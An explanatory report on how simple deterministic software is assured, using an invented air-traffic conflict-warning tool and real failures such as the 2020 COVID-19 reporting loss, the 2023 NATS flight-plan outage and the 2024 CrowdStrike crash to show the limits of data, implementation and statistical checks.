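# How simple deterministic systems are assured, and where the method stops working

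## What does it mean to assure a system, and which systems count as simple?

Assurance means gathering evidence and argument that give people justified confidence in a system. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK's defence science laboratory, bases the amount of assurance a system needs on risk (how likely a failure is, and how bad it would be) and exposure (how many copies are in use, and for how long). Transatlantic passenger aircraft need a great deal of assurance, while a few machines that run briefly may need much less. Assurance doesn't guarantee that a system won't fail, but it gives people good reason to think failure is unlikely.

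Engineers traditionally assure a simple program that follows written rules by checking that it reads and transforms its data correctly and that it carries out the intended procedure. They then run it on historic or simulated data and compare the results with stated performance figures. This works well for some systems and badly for others, depending largely on the sense in which they are "simple".

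### An invented example: the conflict-warning tool

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. On the basic course at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, trainees must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). A conflict arises only when two aircraft are inside both limits at once. The tools that controllers use today predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but they don't suggest what to do.

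The conflict-warning tool in this report is invented, but it belongs to that family. It receives the position and altitude of every aircraft every six seconds. It calculates each aircraft's speed and direction from its last two positions, then projects its path in a straight line for two minutes. If the projection brings two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other, the tool warns the controller. It must miss at most 1% of real conflicts. A real conflict is a pair of aircraft that come that close, or would have if nobody had intervened. The tool must also keep its rate of false warnings below a limit that its buyers state before testing begins.

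The calculation for one pair fits on a few lines. Let *x* and *v* be the horizontal position and velocity of one aircraft relative to the other, and *z* and *w* the vertical position and velocity. The tool must warn exactly when some time *t* between 0 and 120 seconds satisfies both

|*x* + *vt*| < 5 nautical miles and |*z* + *wt*| < 1,000 feet.

Suppose two aircraft are 25 nautical miles apart and flying head-on at 480 knots each. The gap closes at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they are within 5 nautical miles of each other from 75 seconds to 112.5 seconds from now. One flies level. The other starts 2,000 feet higher and descends at 1,500 feet a minute, which puts it within 1,000 feet vertically from 40 seconds to 120 seconds. The two periods overlap, so the tool warns. If the higher aircraft descends at only 520 feet a minute, the vertical gap doesn't shrink to 1,000 feet until about 115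 seconds. By then the aircraft have passed each other and are nearly 6 nautical miles apart, so the tool should give no warning.

### Requirements, specifications and ways of checking them

A requirement describes what the system must achieve in the world, which here is that controllers hear about conflicts in time to act. The 1% limit on missed conflicts is a performance requirement because it sets a measurable target for that aim. A specification describes exactly what the program must compute, which for this tool is the two inequalities and the rule for deriving speed from positions.

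A program can meet its specification and still fail its requirement. Suppose an aircraft begins a turn towards another. Until the turn shows up in the position reports, the tool projects the aircraft straight ahead, so the warning comes late or never. The program contains no coding mistake, but aircraft don't always fly straight. Whether straight-line projection is good enough depends on how aircraft actually fly, which can't be learned from reading the code.

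Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the product meets the user's need. Dstl puts the contrast as "did we build the thing right?" against "did we build the right thing?" But usage varies. Wallace, Ippolito and Cuthill (1996), in *Reference Information for the Software Verification and Validation Process*, a US government guide written for health-care software, count it as validation when engineers confirm that software correctly implements the system requirements assigned to it. They also warn that software verification and validation does not establish whether those system requirements are correct. So a document labelled "verification and validation" may not address whether the requirements were right.

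In a traditional system, requirements and specifications form a chain. Dstl describes how a concise statement of intent leads down to precise statements about small parts, so that engineers can test the parts and relate the results to the behaviour of the whole. The conflict-warning tool, for example, must alert controllers in time, so it projects two minutes ahead. The projection requires a speed, which the tool calculates from two positions in the correct units. An engineer can test each of these links separately and explain why it matters.

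To test a system, an engineer needs a test oracle, which is an independent way to decide whether an output is correct. For the conflict-warning tool, someone can work out cases by hand, as with the head-on pair above, or a second programmer can write the calculation again from the specification and compare the two programs on millions of inputs. For the performance requirement, the oracle is a record of what the aircraft did next. Dstl points out that the correct output of an AI algorithm is often hard to describe, so testers can't run large numbers of tests automatically.

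The oracle also has to be truly independent. If both programmers forget that the two distances must be too small *at the same moment*, their programs will agree, and both will give a false warning for the slow descent.

### Confidence from the process and confidence from the product

Dstl distinguishes two sources of confidence in a system. Process-based assurance is based on which development methods a team chose and whether it followed them. The supplier's track record and professional accreditation also count, but they add little. Product-based assurance is based on examining the finished system, mostly through testing and related checks. An assurance case, the structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, generally contains both.

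Clifton (2019), in lecture slides on computer security at Purdue University, defines assurance as confidence that a system meets its security requirements, and adds that this confidence often rests on development processes. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) accepts that better processes can lead to better software, but finds the link too weak to count as evidence of dependability. In a factory, inspectors sample the goods to judge the production process, and if the process is good, they infer that the unsampled goods are good too. That inference needs large numbers of identical items, and software teams rarely build the same thing twice. The council also noted that even the best-run organisation can produce seriously flawed programs.

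Some process evidence is still needed. Test results apply only to the version tested, so somebody has to show that the conflict-warning tool in the control room is the same version the engineers tested. The council accepts process evidence for that purpose.

The three checks are almost entirely product-based: they look at this program, its data and its results. The National Research Council traces a weakness in this kind of evidence to software's lack of continuity. A beam that holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will hold fifteen, because physical behaviour mostly changes smoothly, but a program can give the right answer for every altitude except one. The council therefore considers testing alone usually insufficient and says it must be supplemented with analysis. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey about validating AI agents, finds that recent evaluation work repeats software engineering's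 lesson that good results are not the same as assurance. Assurance also requires someone to understand why the results are good, which is possible only if the program is simple enough.

### Deterministic does not mean simple

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. The conflict-warning tool is deterministic, and its internal state is the previous position of each aircraft. The definition has to mention internal state because the same position report can set off a warning on Monday but not on Tuesday if the aircraft's position six seconds earlier was different on the two days.

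A simple system is one whose intended behaviour people can write down in full and whose logic a person can follow. Writers often treat deterministic systems as if they were all simple. The UK government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* puts "Rule-Based or Deterministic AI" in one category, calls such systems largely predictable, and directs testers to confirm that all the rules are correct and complete. This advice is sound for the conflict-warning tool but much less helpful for a payroll program with thirty years of amendments and exceptions. The payroll program may be deterministic, producing the same payslip each time it is run on the same data, but that doesn't mean anyone can say beforehand what the payslip should show or follow how the program calculates it.

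A system can be deterministic without written rules for its behaviour. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a computer replica of the airspace managed by London Area Control, a UK air traffic control centre. The replica predicts flight paths partly from patterns learned from past flights. Normally it produces a range of plausible paths, but it also has a deterministic mode that returns only the most likely one. This mode removes the randomness, but the predictions still depend partly on the learned patterns.

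Written rules aren't enough to make a system simple either. The clearest case is Hawk, a prototype that Carvell and colleagues tested in simulated air traffic control. Unlike a warning tool, Hawk issues instructions to aircraft. Its developers wrote its rules after long interviews with experts and arranged the rules in a decision tree, with some for keeping aircraft apart and others for shortening their routes. In January 2025, a certified assessor working from instructors' reports graded Hawk unsatisfactory in all four skills assessed. That August, after revisions, it earned satisfactory grades in all but safety.

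According to the comments on its safety, Hawk had kept the aircraft separated throughout, but the assessor objected to one unsafe instruction and to six occasions on which Hawk failed to *ensure* separation, meaning to give instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if a pilot reacted slowly or the weather changed. A patient reader could presumably follow each of Hawk's rules, but nobody had managed to write down in full the behaviour that the rules were meant to produce, so experienced instructors had to watch Hawk at work and judge it. Hawk therefore isn't simple by the definition above, even if its decision tree is easy to read.

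A simple program can also be nondeterministic. Suppose a program picks one warning in every hundred at random for a supervisor to review. Its intended behaviour fits in a sentence and its logic in a few lines, yet two runs on the same day's traffic will pick different warnings. Engineers can control this kind of randomness by recording the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. With the same seed the program makes the same picks, so it is deterministic if the seed counts as part of the input. The airspace replica's developers use seeds in this way to generate as many test scenarios as they like and reproduce any of them.

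Simplicity is a matter of degree, and most working software is less simple than we would like. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) writes that traditional systems are trusted because they have provable properties and known limits, whereas he calls AI systems opaque and unpredictable. His description of traditional systems fits the conflict-warning tool, but it seems too generous for traditional software in general because, according to the National Research Council, limited testing rarely gives compelling evidence of what a program will do under all conditions.

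### The three checks

The names for these checks vary. Older texts refer to checking "data manipulation", which means transforming data by reading, converting, cleaning and combining it, not falsifying it. Guidance on data safety from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) uses "manipulate" in the same sense, but "data handling" is less likely to be misread. According to the same guidance, many standards treat data much like software, although the two can have very different properties. That difference is a good reason to check data separately.

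The three checks cover data handling, implementation, and statistical performance. Passing them can justify using a system only under certain conditions. None of them is a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for ways a system could contribute to harm.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar division of work for a real project, the airspace replica, which receives radar data every six seconds, like the invented tool. The team argues separately that the incoming data match the real world, that the software represents those data faithfully, and that the predicted flight paths match the recorded ones. (A further argument concerns the AI agents that use the replica.) Each argument depends on the one before it, so a prediction that matches corrupted data proves nothing. The separation also helps to locate faults, because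 when the team plays recorded flights through the software without predicting anything, any errors cannot come from the predictor. For the software that represents real flights, which contains no learned parts, the team relies largely on stated requirements and on unit tests, which each check one function. The team has so far identified the evidence it needs, and does not claim to have finished.

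For the conflict-warning tool, the data-handling check would test whether the tool assigns every position to the right aircraft, in the right units and at the right time, even when a report is late or missing. The implementation check would test whether the program calculates speeds, projects paths and compares distances exactly as specified for every arrangement of aircraft, including the head-on pair. The statistical check would use recorded and simulated traffic to test whether missed conflicts and false warnings are rare enough to support the claim that the tool will stay within its two limits in use.

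## Why can three checks be enough?

Suppose two aircraft are about to come too close and the conflict-warning tool gives no warning. Then the tool had wrong data about at least one of them, the program did something other than the specified calculation, or the specified calculation fails to predict this conflict even when done properly on correct data. There is no other possible cause, because a program that faithfully performs the specified calculation on correct data will give the right answer if the calculation is right for those data.

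The argument for three checks is that each addresses a different source of error. Engineers check data handling to rule out wrong data and check the implementation to rule out a program that departs from its specification. They then use statistical tests to measure how often the specified calculation is wrong about real aircraft.

The formula describes common practice rather than one author's theory, but the National Research Council has published a close equivalent. It divides the work into checking the software, checking the domain assumptions (what engineers take to be true of the world around the software), and checking that the two together have the right effect. The Council expects engineers to argue for that combined effect and domain experts to confirm the assumptions behind it. With the three checks, engineers replace much of the argument with measurement, by running the tool on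 a large amount of traffic and counting its mistakes.

### How the errors add up

The tool is allowed to miss 1% of real conflicts, so the argument needs numbers. Among all real conflicts, let *a* be the share for which the tool has wrong data, *b* the share for which the program departs from its specification, and *c* the share that the specified calculation would miss even with correct data. Every missed conflict falls into at least one of these groups, so

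share of conflicts missed ≤ *a* + *b* + *c*.

If engineers can show that wrong data affect at most 0.2% of conflicts and that the program never departs from its specification, the calculation itself can be allowed to miss up to 0.8%. The true total will usually be lower than the sum of these limits, because many errors do no harm. For example, an altitude that is off by 50 feet rarely changes whether the tool warns.

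A replay, in which engineers run the tool on recorded traffic, measures the combined effect of all these errors, but it does not replace the other two checks. It contains only the situations that arose during the recording, and a program fault may appear only in a rarer one. The recording can also hide errors in the data. Suppose the radar feed places one aircraft 1,000 feet too high, and the testers use the same feed to decide which pairs really came too close. The tool then misses a conflict that is also missing from the record, so the testers count the result as a success. Only a separate check of the data against another source would reveal the mistake.

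### Facts about the world

The weakest link is usually the one between the specification and the requirement. Michael Jackson, a software consultant in London, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked out what that link has to contain. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes it as

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*.

*R* is the requirement and *S* is the specification. *E* is a list of facts about the environment, which is the part of the world that the machine affects and responds to. These facts hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that *R* follows from *E* and *S* by deduction. Jackson insists that the deduction use no other knowledge of the environment. If engineers merely asserted that *R* holds whenever *E* and *S* do, they would be making another claim about the world and would need evidence for it too.

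Jackson illustrates the idea with a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the controller can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. Its design therefore relies on two facts about the equipment. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. A controller that switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car rises 10 inches instead of 8, it will stop 1.75 inches too high, even though the controller still meets its specification.

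*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives rules that a requirement must satisfy before a programmer can treat it as a specification. The requirement can mention only events and conditions that the machine shares with its environment. It can constrain only what the machine directly controls. And the machine must be able to decide what to do from the past and present alone.

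Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without payment, but the machine can detect only coins and pushes on the barrier, not people entering. It can also lock and unlock the barrier. A visitor has to push before entering, each push admits one person, and nobody can push a locked barrier. A program that allows no more pushes than coins will therefore keep out anyone who hasn't been paid for.

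The requirement for the conflict-warning tool breaks the rule about the future. Controllers want to hear about aircraft that *will* come too close, and no program can look that up. The specification replaces the future with a projection from past positions, which is legitimate only if *E* contains facts such as these:

- The reported positions and altitudes are accurate, and each belongs to the right aircraft.
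- Aircraft keep their speed and direction for the next two minutes.
- Two minutes gives the controller and the pilot enough time to act.
- Controllers notice the warnings and understand them.

If the positions are right and both aircraft fly straight, the projected paths are the real ones, so the tool warns about every pair that will come too close within two minutes. Because reports arrive every six seconds, the warning for aircraft the tool is already following comes between 114 and 120 seconds before they are inside both limits. That is long enough for the controller to act, if the last two facts above also hold.

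The earlier example of a turning aircraft showed that one of these facts is sometimes false. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that isn't strictly true but is true enough for the purpose. Straight-line flight may be such a falsehood, but a strict deduction can't rest on it, so the statistical check has to measure how often the tool misses a conflict because an aircraft turned or changed speed.

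The three checks cover some items on the list better than others. The data-handling check covers the accuracy of positions, and the statistical check covers straight-line flight. Unless people take part in the tests, neither check shows whether two minutes is long enough or whether controllers respond. The National Research Council says that if a system is dependable only when people act in certain ways, the evidence should include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. It also gives the example of an airborne collision-avoidance system that works for two aircraft closing at less than Mach 1 but fails at Mach 2, because the alerts come too late.

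Engineers can also invalidate the argument by listing something the system must achieve as a fact that already holds. *Optative or indicative?*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives the example of the minimum distance between aircraft, which the air traffic control system has to ensure. If engineers list that distance as a fact, they assume that no two aircraft ever come too close, so a warning tool would meet its requirement even if it never issued a warning.

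Jackson says that *E* must describe the environment with the machine installed and working, not as it was before, and notes that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict. Controllers who come to trust the tool may scan the radar less carefully, so a missed warning would matter more than it did during the trial.

### The conditions

The argument for the three checks depends on several conditions, and it fails in a different way without each of them.

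| Condition | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| A complete specification | In any situation it leaves out, nobody can say whether the program's output is correct. |
| Logic that people can follow | Engineers have no good reason to expect untested cases to turn out like the tested ones. |
| Repeatable behaviour with little hidden state | A passed test shows only what happened on that run. |
| A test oracle | The tests produce outputs that nobody can mark right or wrong. |
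| Test data that resemble operation | The measured error rate applies to different traffic from the traffic that controllers will see. |
| A required failure rate high enough to test | No affordable amount of testing can show that the system meets its target. |
| A requirement that captures what matters | The system can pass every check and still be useless or harmful. |

The conflict-warning tool satisfies most of these conditions, but even its specification has gaps. The two inequalities don't define what the program should do when a position report is missing, or when an aircraft appears for the first time and has no earlier position. Until somebody decides, a tester can't call the program's behaviour in those cases right or wrong.

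An oracle has to be able to expose the errors that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)) / (*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*)),

where *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence. It is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for weak evidence.

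One claim is that the tool's program correctly requires both distances to be too small at the same moment. The evidence is that it agrees with a second program on a million inputs. If a correct program would certainly pass this comparison, and a faulty one had only a 2% chance of passing because the second programmer worked independently, the measure would be 0.96. If the second programmer started from a copy of the first program, a faulty program might have a 90% chance of passing, and the measure would drop to 0.05, even though the million agreements would look the same. These percentages are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements of high, medium and low to exact figures, but comparing the chances of a correct and a faulty program passing is worthwhile either way.

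They also divide the claim that a test process is sound into three parts: the oracle is sound, the procedure is sound, and the tested software is proven to be the software in use. The conclusion follows only with a further claim, supported by its own evidence, that nothing else could undermine the tests. Any argument that divides a problem into parts needs a claim of this kind. Logic alone establishes it for wrong warnings, because the three sources of error cover every case, but not for harm in general. The tool could give all the right warnings and still slow down the radar display that runs on the same computer.

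### What determinism adds

Because the conflict-warning tool is deterministic, if it handles the head-on pair correctly once, it will do so on every later run that starts from the same internal state. Engineers can also reproduce a missed conflict by rerunning the program on the recorded positions, then use the same positions to confirm that their repair works.

Hidden state takes both advantages away. In *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems* (Electronic Design), Chris Hobbs of QNX describes a tiny program in which two threads, sequences of instructions running side by side, both add to the same number. The program can finish with 2, although the final number looks certain to be between 10 and 20 and fell in that range in all 10,000 runs. Automated analysis of the design can find a 90-step sequence that leads to 2. The result depends on the order in which the computer switches between the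 threads, which the tester neither sees nor controls, so even a short program isn't necessarily repeatable.

A deterministic program that passes its tests can still fail on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, two aircraft might fly side by side, 4 nautical miles apart, at the same speed and in the same direction, while one descends towards the other's altitude. Their relative horizontal velocity is zero, so a program can't divide by it to calculate when they will be too close. If the programmer handled this by skipping such pairs, the program will miss this conflict every time. A test generator that picks speeds at random, to many decimal places, will almost never produce two equal velocities. Real position reports are rounded, so they could produce equal velocities quite often.

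The National Research Council accepts that testing every possible input amounts to proof, and Electronic Design calls exhaustive testing adequate for relatively simple deterministic systems that run one sequence of instructions at a time. In practice, very few systems are simple enough. For example, the inputs for one pair of aircraft might include their relative position, to the nearest hundredth of a nautical mile in a square 100 miles across, and their altitude difference, up to 10,000 feet either way in steps of 25 feet. They might also include changes over six seconds of up to 1.6 nautical miles in each horizontal direction and 300 feet vertically. These ranges give about 200 million billion possible inputs, and a computer running a million tests a second would need more than 6,000 years to test them all.

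Engineers therefore leave almost every input untested, even for this small tool. They can still be confident about the untested inputs if they have read the program, seen that the same few lines handle every pair, and looked for special cases such as zero velocity. Determinism alone can't give them this confidence, which comes from understanding the program.

### Near-complete understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that conventional assurance rests on near-complete understanding. Engineers have to know how the system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and why anyone should believe they have done this correctly. Testing can't replace this understanding for the most critical systems, such as airliners, because no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the very low failure rates they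 need.

In the approach Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers begin with a hazard analysis and change the design as they find hazards. This gives them requirements that should keep the whole system safe in its assumed environment. Bloomfield and Rushby say that describing this environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the project. Engineers then verify that the specification satisfies the requirements (intent) and that the implementation satisfies the specification (correctness). They also show that anything in the program that doesn't come from the requirements does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). For example, a programmer who needs only a few trigonometric functions may install a whole mathematical library, which adds code the requirements don't call for.

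Of these tasks, only correctness has a direct counterpart among the three checks. The statistical check partly replaces the argument for intent, since it measures whether the specified calculation works well enough on the test traffic. None of the checks replaces innocuity or the hazard analysis. So the three checks can be enough for the conflict-warning tool only if somebody has already looked for ways it could cause harm and made sure that the parts of the program outside the calculation are harmless. That is a realistic amount of work for a small program.

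Near-complete understanding is harder to achieve for most software, and is probably better read as a standard than as a description of what usually happens. Bloomfield cites a joint initiative by four US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, which identified a "software understanding gap". For decades, investment in producing software has outstripped investment in understanding it, so the people who depend on systems can't verify how they behave. He adds that even with a mathematical proof that software is correct, people still need to know whether the models behind the proof apply to the real world.

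Engineers can run the three checks on a system that nobody understands, and the results may look just as good. Bloomfield warns that people often believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A reviewer can easily ask for such an explanation of the conflict-warning tool. Before anyone runs the program, an engineer should be able to work out on paper whether it will warn about the pair with the slow descent, and why.

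## How is the handling of data checked?

The invented radar that feeds the conflict-warning tool sends a short message for each aircraft it detects. One message contains an aircraft's identity code, the time of the measurement, a horizontal distance of 40 nautical miles from the radar, a bearing of 30 degrees clockwise from north, and an altitude of 1,400 in units of 25 feet. Before the tool can compare this aircraft with any other, it has to convert the message into a position, altitude and time in the form it uses for every aircraft. A mistake at any step of the conversion can produce a wrong number that looks reasonable.

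### One report, step by step

The message first has to arrive intact. The radar adds a checksum, which is a number calculated from the rest of the message, and the tool repeats the calculation. If the results differ, something changed on the way. A checksum can't reveal a message that never arrived, so engineers also compare the number of messages sent with the number received. If the radar sent 312 messages in one rotation and the tool received 309, up to three aircraft may be missing from the picture.

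Next the program decodes the message by splitting a string of digits into fields. If it starts reading the altitude one digit too late, it gets "400" and the first digit of the next field. These four digits pass a format check, which tests the length and type of each field, but fail a range check because they give an altitude of at least 100,000 feet.

The program then converts units, multiplying 1,400 by 25 to get 35,000 feet. A programmer used to altitudes in hundreds of feet might multiply by 100 instead, and a range check would reject the resulting 140,000 feet. But an aircraft at 9,000 feet sends the number 360, and the same mistake puts it at 36,000 feet, where many aircraft fly. Range checks can't catch errors that produce plausible values, so testers also need known pairs, which are inputs whose correct outputs somebody has worked out by hand.

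Converting the coordinates means replacing distance and bearing with distances east and north. The aircraft is 40 × sin 30° = 20 nautical miles east of the radar and 40 × cos 30° = 34.6 north. Mathematicians usually measure angles anticlockwise from east, and a programmer who does the same will swap the two numbers, which moves the aircraft by more than 20 nautical miles. A known pair with a bearing of 45 degrees won't expose the mistake, because the two numbers are then equal. A whole day of traffic from one radar won't expose it either. The swap mirrors the entire picture, so the distances between aircraft and the warnings stay correct until a second radar is connected.

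The radar rotates and measures each aircraft at a different moment, so the tool has to adjust all the positions to a common time. If the program uses the time when a message arrived instead of the time when the measurement was made, a three-second network delay misplaces an aircraft flying at 480 knots by 0.4 nautical miles. The tool can catch this by comparing the two times and raising an alarm when the gap grows. Keane and colleagues propose a similar warning for live data in the airspace replica.

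Some messages come without an altitude. If the program stores a zero, it records the aircraft as being at sea level, and the tool will never warn about a conflict with anything at cruising height. The specification has to define what should happen instead. For example, the tool might have to show the controller that this aircraft can't be checked. Testers can then send messages with each field left blank in turn.

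Finally, the tool stores the position so that it can calculate a speed when the next report comes. If two aircraft carry the same identity code by mistake, their positions end up in one track that jumps back and forth. Keane and colleagues warn that this fault produces implausible speeds, which a cleaning program may then delete instead of separating the two aircraft. To sort out such cases, an engineer needs a record of each position's source radar, the original message and the version of the software that converted it.

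### How a timing error delays a warning

To calculate an aircraft's speed, the tool has to divide the distance flown by the time between two position reports. Suppose the programmer knew that reports come every six seconds and divided by six. The tool works for years, until its owner connects a long-range radar that turns once every 12 seconds. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 1.6 nautical miles between reports from this radar, and the tool calculates its speed as 960 knots.

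The head-on pair is again 25 nautical miles apart, with each aircraft flying at 480 knots. The level aircraft is on the new radar. The other is 2,000 feet higher, still on the old radar, and this time descends at 600 feet a minute.

| | Correct speeds | Faulty speed for one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 960 knots | 1,440 knots |
| Within 5 nautical miles | 75 to 112.5 seconds from now | 50 to 75 seconds from now |
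| Within 1,000 feet | 100 to 120 seconds from now | 100 to 120 seconds from now |
| Result | Warning | No warning |

The aircraft will be too close in 100 seconds, and a correct tool would have warned the controller about 20 seconds ago. The faulty tool calculates that they will have passed each other before their altitudes come close. It does warn eventually, because it keeps receiving correct new positions, but the two periods in its calculation don't overlap until the aircraft are 5 nautical miles apart. The controller gets at most 25 seconds' notice instead of nearly two minutes.

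A range check on speed would catch the 960 knots, but it would miss an aircraft flying at 250 knots, which the tool would show at a plausible 500. A known pair with two positions 12 seconds apart would catch both errors, and testers could have run it before anyone connected the radar. If the tool responds to a failed range check by silently dropping the aircraft, the controller gets no warning.

### Dimensions of data quality

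Nobody can follow every record by hand, so engineers also describe the quality of a whole data set along several dimensions. Keane and colleagues use a well-known list of dimensions from the Data Management Association, a professional body. The table applies six of them to radar data.

| Dimension | Meaning | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Nothing the system needs is missing | A track has a gap of several reports |
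| Validity | Values have the right format and lie in the permitted range | An altitude of 140,000 feet |
| Accuracy | Values match the world | An aircraft at 9,000 feet appears at 36,000 |
| Consistency | Values that ought to agree do agree | Measured and calculated altitudes differ widely |
| Uniqueness | Each item appears once, under its own identifier | Two flights share a code |
| Timeliness | The data are recent enough, or from the right period, for their use | A position arrives ten seconds late |

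A program can check validity, and much of uniqueness and consistency, from the data alone. Accuracy is harder because checking it requires comparing the data with the world, or at least with another source. In Keane and colleagues' records of controllers' instructions, the recording system sometimes enters "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The team could find these errors by going back to the radio transmissions, but not for millions of flights, so they use radar data to measure how long each pilot waited before acting and relabel the instructions accordingly. This correction depends on the quality of the radar data, which the team therefore has to check first.

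The list doesn't include pass marks, and how much error is acceptable depends on how the data is used. A 50-foot error in altitude rarely affects the tool's warnings, but it would be too large for a system that measures how precisely pilots hold their altitude.

### Lost COVID-19 records, 2020

In autumn 2020, an automated process in England used Excel spreadsheets to pass positive COVID-19 results from a laboratory database to the national contact tracers. As testing expanded, some of the files exceeded a size limit and the process failed to load them. Researchers have put the limit at 65,536 rows, the maximum in an old Excel format, although the government denied that an old format was the cause.

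According to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), the daily figures left out 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October, and 11,968 of them belonged to the last three days. The shortfall averaged nearly 800 cases a day over the first five days and about 4,000 a day over the last three. The missing check was a reconciliation of counts. Comparing each day's positive results in the laboratory database with the number that reached the contact tracers would have made the gap obvious within days at most. Format and range checks could not have revealed the loss because they examine only the records that arrive.

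Everyone who tested positive still got their own result on time, so the delay affected mainly the people they might have infected. In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) counted 15,861 affected cases and compared them with other cases from the same days. Contact tracing took six days on average instead of three. Among the next round of contacts outside the household, 7.9% caught the virus, against 5.9% in the comparison group. The study found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths, although deaths were so rare that it could have missed a small difference in them.

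According to an earlier model, the error might have caused up to a third more infections and 30–40% more deaths. Findlater and colleagues followed actual people and their contacts, which seems to be better evidence, but they could count infections only among contacts someone had named.

### One code for two places, 2023

On 28 August 2023, NATS's flight-plan system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The system was designed to pick out the part of each route that crosses UK airspace and pass it on for controllers to use. The plan was in a valid format and contained the route the airline had filed. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, had added a longer list of waypoints, which are named points along the route.

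Waypoint codes are not unique. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) cites an estimate that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. The program found where the flight would enter UK airspace, then searched the airline's original route for the exit point. The route listed neither that point nor the next waypoint along, so the program then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL, and found a match. But the DVL in the airline's route was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville according to NATS's preliminary report (2023).

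The flight now seemed to leave the UK long before it arrived. The program detected that this was impossible and shut itself down, so that no wrong route could reach a controller. The backup system ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds. The plan stayed at the front of the queue, so the system failed again each time it reconnected. Staff could type in about 60 plans an hour, while the system handled about 800 in a typical busy hour. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the review puts the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.

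The last check in this chain worked, and NATS recorded no safety incidents. But the program lacked an earlier check that two waypoints with the same code were the same place. NATS had described such a check in its design document, and it would have made the program disregard a duplicate code that came before the aircraft entered UK airspace. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, acknowledged that it had missed this rule when it wrote the program.

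NATS argues in its final report that the failure required six features to coincide in one flight plan, and that this combination would have been extremely hard to predict. The system had already processed more than 15 million plans, and its testers had used large volumes of historic and simulated ones. But the review panel expected the manufacturer to test the rule and NATS to confirm that it worked before accepting the system.

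The panel has the better argument. A tester who sets out to check the rule about duplicates has to build a plan in which the rule makes a difference, and that plan would have had the same six features, so nobody needed to guess the combination. NATS offers the partial explanation that it never turned all the steps in its design document into formal requirements. A tester who worked from the formal list might never have seen the rule.

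The designers also had to decide what to do with a plan that failed the check. Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that it had not designed the system to set such a plan aside because later messages can amend earlier ones, so a lost message might corrupt those that follow. NATS added that the software couldn't distinguish one faulty plan from many. These are good reasons for caution, but the manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main system.

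### Configuration data, and the CrowdStrike update of 2024

Configuration data describe the system rather than the world. The conflict-warning tool might keep its limits of 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet in a settings file, along with the position and rotation time of each radar. If somebody changes the 5 to a 3, the tool will warn about fewer pairs, just as if a programmer had rewritten the code, and the old test results will no longer apply. A change to configuration data therefore needs the same control as a change to code: a version number, review by a second person, a rerun of the tests, and a gradual release that engineers can reverse.

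In practice, configuration data often gets less attention than code. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, writes that data is "as important as code and less often validated". Her example is the security company CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company updates Falcon with files of patterns that help it recognise attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, not code.

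In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but its program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because the last field in every file held a wildcard, which matches any value, so the program never read the missing one. On 19 July a new file required a particular value in field 21. The program tried to read a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed the computer. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, a news report on the outage, gives Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million affected devices.

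Before releasing the file, CrowdStrike used a validation program to compare it with the definition of the pattern, which listed 21 fields, and found that they matched. But the definition didn't match the program that would read the file. When the company built the software, it didn't check that the number of fields equaled the number of values, and the program didn't check the length of the list before reading from it. The 12 automated test cases missed the problem because they all had a wildcard in the last field. Microsoft's certification missed it too, because it covered each version of Falcon with the pattern files that existed at the time.

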